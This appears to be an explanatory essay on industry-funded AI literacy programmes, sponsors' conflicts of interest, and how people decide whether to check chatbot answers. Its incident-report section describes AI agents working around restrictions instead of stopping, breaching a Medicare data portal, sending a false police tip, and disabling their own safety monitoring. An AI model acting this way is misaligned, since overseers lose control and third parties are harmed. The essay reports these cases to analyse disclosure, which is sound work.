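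Under the agreement, companies must explain their tools to families in plain language. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準*, Anthropic's explanations must cover the AI's limits. But Microsoft's public summary, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, lists ten protections, and none requires companies to publish how often their tools get things wrong. The definitions in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) also limit the agreement to educational products used under a school's contract, so it doesn't cover a pupil who does homework with a personal chatbot account.

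The president of AFT's New York City affiliate said the agreement lets districts end contracts and seek damages from companies that break the rules, according to AFT. Common Dreams quoted the children's advocate Josh Golin as saying that the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools" and that legislators should have set enforceable standards for the whole industry.

### Programmes built around one chatbot

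Anthropic's Claude Corps has far fewer learners and a much larger budget. The company has committed $150 million to place 1,000 early-career fellows with American non-profits for a year, on salaries of $85,000. They will help organisations such as food banks and youth charities use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic leads the strategy, the non-profit CodePath employs the fellows, and another non-profit, Social Finance, leads the evaluation.

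Claude Corps is designed as product training. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, a host must be a customer of Claude's discounted service for non-profits, and each fellow gets up to $2,500 in Claude licences and credits. When the year ends, the host keeps and must maintain the tools the fellow built, which gives it a reason to keep paying for Claude.

Still, this would be an expensive way to win customers. Salaries alone will cost about $85 million, and a food bank with two fellows won't buy much software. The programme makes more commercial sense if it grows as far beyond 1,000 fellows as Anthropic hopes.

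In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of the very rich, objects to companies defining their own public duties, saying that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. CodePath's chief executive replies, in effect, that somebody has to help the charities, schools and governments that usually adopt technology late. Jennifer Blatz, whose education network will host two fellows, wants her staff to understand that AI is a tool and "not the whole strategy". All three could be right, since a fellow may help a charity a lot even if nobody independent checks how well the new tools work.

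Anthropic also offers Claude and training to more than 100,000 teachers and alumni of Teach For All, a network of teaching organisations in 63 countries. About 530 attended the first series of online classes in November 2025, or roughly one in 190 of those with access. Anthropic reports that a teacher in Liberia who was new to AI built an interactive climate curriculum within weeks of the training, but it doesn't say whether anyone checked the climate science.

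OpenAI is working with CodeAI, the non-profit behind the Code.org website, to teach schoolchildren about AI. CodeAI's *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation* (2026) quotes its chief executive as wanting every student to be able to catch AI's mistakes and "know when to stop trusting it", a goal close to calibrated trust. The two organisations plan to introduce millions of students to AI through a programme called the Hour of AI. CodeAI can also consult OpenAI's experts as it develops a free year-long course, but it seems to remain in charge of the content. The announcement doesn't include the amount OpenAI is paying or a plan to find out whether students learn when to stop trusting a chatbot.

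Companies give teachers the products too. OpenAI has a free version of ChatGPT for teachers, and Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026.

### What the lessons contain

Anthropic's open online course AI Fluency has 12 lessons. Two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed its framework in 2023 and 2024 and then wrote the course with Anthropic. In *About this course*, Dakan and Feller (2025) say that Ireland's Higher Education Authority supported the work. They intend the framework to apply to any company's AI, but the exercises use Claude.

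The lesson on judging answers in Anthropic's *AI Fluency* has a good exercise in which learners choose a subject they know well, ask Claude for three explanations of some part of it, and look for mistakes. They are much more likely to notice a failure than a passenger in a driverless taxi is, because they already know the right answer. The exercise then raises the right question, how someone without their knowledge would cope, and has learners discuss it with Claude.

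Three explanations are too few to show how reliable Claude is. A chatbot that made independent mistakes in 60% of its explanations would still get all three right about 6% of the time. Someone who finds a mistake learns something more definite, but only about one subject.

The lesson includes no error rates. Another of Anthropic's lessons candidly lists the limits of Claude-like systems, including invented facts, out-of-date knowledge and trouble with complex reasoning. But a learner can't tell from the list whether to expect an invented fact in one answer out of ten or one out of a thousand. The course dates from 2025, and models have become much better at complex reasoning since then, so a learner who believes the warning about it might now trust them too little on a hard problem.

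A companion course is aimed more directly at tracking. Anthropic wants learners to be able to place a task on a "capability-to-limitation continuum" and recognise different kinds of mistake. They study how a model predicts text, what knowledge it has and how its working memory functions, and they try something out after each topic. If the course works, people should come to trust the chatbot more on some tasks and less on others, as they did after campaign B in the worked example, but the course description isn't evidence that it works.

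OpenAI's *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) sets out what the company thinks schools should do for teenagers. It recommends that trainee teachers learn to identify tasks they shouldn't automate. It also suggests that a history class compare an AI summary with the original documents, so that pupils can see what the AI left out or got wrong.

OpenAI asks school authorities to "speed adoption" with catalogues of pre-approved tools, and asks AI companies to cut their prices so that cost doesn't push schools into using AI before teachers are ready. Elsewhere it says that teachers should set the pace. Letting teachers set the pace is compatible with faster adoption only while teachers want to move quickly, and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) now wants to keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools.

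### When alarm pays

Issue campaigns have more money than most industry-funded teaching. Build American AI had about $50 million for its campaign in favour of data centres, more than twice the academy's five-year budget. Its backers, and those of the allied political fund Leading the Future, would gain if the public worried less about the industry.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which argues for stronger AI safeguards. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) called for laws that would let governments check AI companies' safety claims, fine the companies and ultimately block models that could cause a catastrophe.

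Warnings can also be good for business. To explain why safeguards were urgent, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. That is a reason for concern, but it is also impressive to potential buyers. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Rules on testing and security would cost every developer money, but developers that already meet them would pay the least.

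A reputation for caution can also attract customers. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press that honesty had served the company well "because people who like that really like us". One of the teachers at the New York training day had switched from ChatGPT to Claude the month before because she was worried about data privacy. She switched after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance. The refusal may reflect the company's principles, but it is weak evidence about how Claude handles pupils' data, and Anthropic didn't sign the union's privacy agreement until November. The refusal provides no evidence about whether Claude's lesson plans are accurate.

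The warnings could still be true. A government with the power to block dangerous models could block Claude, and Anthropic gave up sales by releasing Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders. The backers of Build American AI could also be right that people exaggerate the harm data centres do. In both cases, readers need evidence that doesn't come from the sponsor.

Anthropic says that Public First Action can't use Anthropic's donations to influence the election of any candidate. Koltai found that groups linked to Public First Action had advertised for candidates. Both can be true, because other donors may have paid for the advertisements. But a restricted gift can still help candidates indirectly if it covers costs that those donors would otherwise have paid.

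Alarm about AI may not make people trust chatbots less. Someone who hears that AI can break into any computer might reasonably conclude that it can also work out a tax bill. Reassuring and alarming campaigns could therefore have opposite effects on voters' views of regulation while both lead them to expect too much of chatbots. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people one advertisement or the other and then asking how many tax bills out of 100 a chatbot would get right.

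### What an incident report lets a reader infer

AI companies also publish information that could lower trust in their products. One example is the system card, a technical report that a developer releases with a new model on how the model did in tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents misbehaving.

OpenAI had published 19 such cases by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A reader can't turn that number into a failure rate without knowing two other numbers:

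- Failure rate = reported cases / (tasks the agents did × share of failures the company noticed)

If the agents did a million tasks and the 19 failures OpenAI noticed were half the total, the failure rate would be about one in 26,000. If they did 10,000 tasks, it would be about one in 260. In either case, a competitor that published nothing would look better than OpenAI, at least to readers who don't find a lack of published failures suspicious.

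The incidents also involve a different kind of task from those most people give a chatbot. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This gives lay readers a reason to be careful about what they permit an agent to do, but they cannot use the report to estimate how often Claude makes mistakes in ordinary tasks, such as reading a hospital letter.

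The disclosures were often slow. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

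Part of such a delay can be innocent, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI was quicker in October, when it described two recent cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring and admitted it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The AFT agreement requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours. A similar deadline for reporting agents' misbehavior would speed up disclosure, though it wouldn't help companies notice failures sooner.

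System cards come out with the model, and their test results can include error rates. But someone who wants help with a housing claim would have to find the right card, work out which test resembles their question and know which model version they are using. A facts box like the one for medicines would help them more.

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. The two expect to invest at least $1 billion in developing this kind of evaluation. Two weeks later, Anthropic listed Accenture among the firms whose staff are training at its $100 million Claude Frontier Academy, which teaches engineers to deploy AI in large businesses. Accenture will therefore evaluate models from a company whose products it probably also hopes to install for clients. Its findings may be sound, but the insurers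 who checked Waymo's crash record didn't have that conflict of interest.

### Why people rely on what they disapprove of

An October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of people thought AI was developing too fast. Yet the surveys by Gottfried and colleagues and by the University of Melbourne and KPMG showed that some people use chatbots while doubting the companies that make them, and that many rely on AI's answers without evaluating them.

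These results are easier to reconcile if one thinks about when it is worth checking an answer. Suppose checking would always reveal a mistake. Then a person should check if:

- p × L > c

Here p is how likely they think the answer is to be wrong, L is what they would lose by acting on a wrong answer, and c is what they would spend to check the answer, including their time.

Suppose a man thinks a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong. A mistake about a train ticket would cost him $10, and checking would take time worth $5 to him. His expected loss from not checking is 0.2 × $10 = $2, so he doesn't check. If bad news about the chatbot doubles his estimate of its error rate, his expected loss rises to $4 and he still doesn't check. His opinion of the company's honesty affects his decision only if it changes that estimate, and his view of how fast AI is developing may have no effect.

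He isn't relying on the chatbot too much so far, but he would be if the ticket were non-refundable and a mistake cost him $200, because his expected loss would then be $40. So approval of AI companies could fall for years while overreliance stayed the same or got worse, especially if people started using chatbots for higher-stakes decisions without changing their habits. Making answers easier to check might help more than another warning. A course could teach people the quickest way to check a fare or a drug dose, for example.

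People can even worry about AI because they believe it works well, the same belief that can lead to overtrust. For example, someone may think AI is developing too fast because they expect it to do their job well enough to replace them. A company that responded to the AP-NORC poll by teaching people to have more confidence in its chatbot's answers would be addressing a concern about reliability that many of them hadn't raised.

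### What the sponsors measure

In their announcements, the sponsors mostly give expected or actual numbers of people. AFT aims to reach 400,000 teachers, CodeAI expects millions of students, and Anthropic reports attendance at its Teach For All classes and more than 200 applications for an advanced group. Claude Corps has the most detailed evaluation plan, which is to measure how far host organisations advance their missions and how fellows' skills and careers develop. The first group of about 100 fellows was due to start in October 2026, so full-year results can't appear before late 2027.

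These are reasonable things to measure, but none of the four announcements mentions a test of whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without such a test, neither defenders nor critics can show whether the programmes calibrate trust or inflate it. The classroom experiments in Estonia and France did include such tests, but those experiments evaluated other lessons.

Claude Corps could fill much of this gap at little extra cost, because its fellows learn how to run an AI evaluation before they start. One of Anthropic's example projects is a tool that directs a legal aid clinic's callers to the right kind of help. A fellow could test it on 200 past calls whose correct destination the clinic already knows, and measure its accuracy separately for evictions, debts and family disputes. The staff would estimate those accuracy figures before seeing the results. Hosts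 could repeat the estimates during the year in the short monthly surveys they already have to fill in.

The study could also include a comparison group. Anthropic plans to defer qualified hosts if too many apply, and two more groups of fellows start in 2027. If Anthropic chose at random which hosts had to wait, Social Finance could compare the staff's estimates at organisations with and without a fellow. The results would apply mainly to organisations that are already keen on AI, since Anthropic selects hosts partly for their enthusiasm. But the clinic would benefit whatever the study found, because it would know which callers should speak to a person first.
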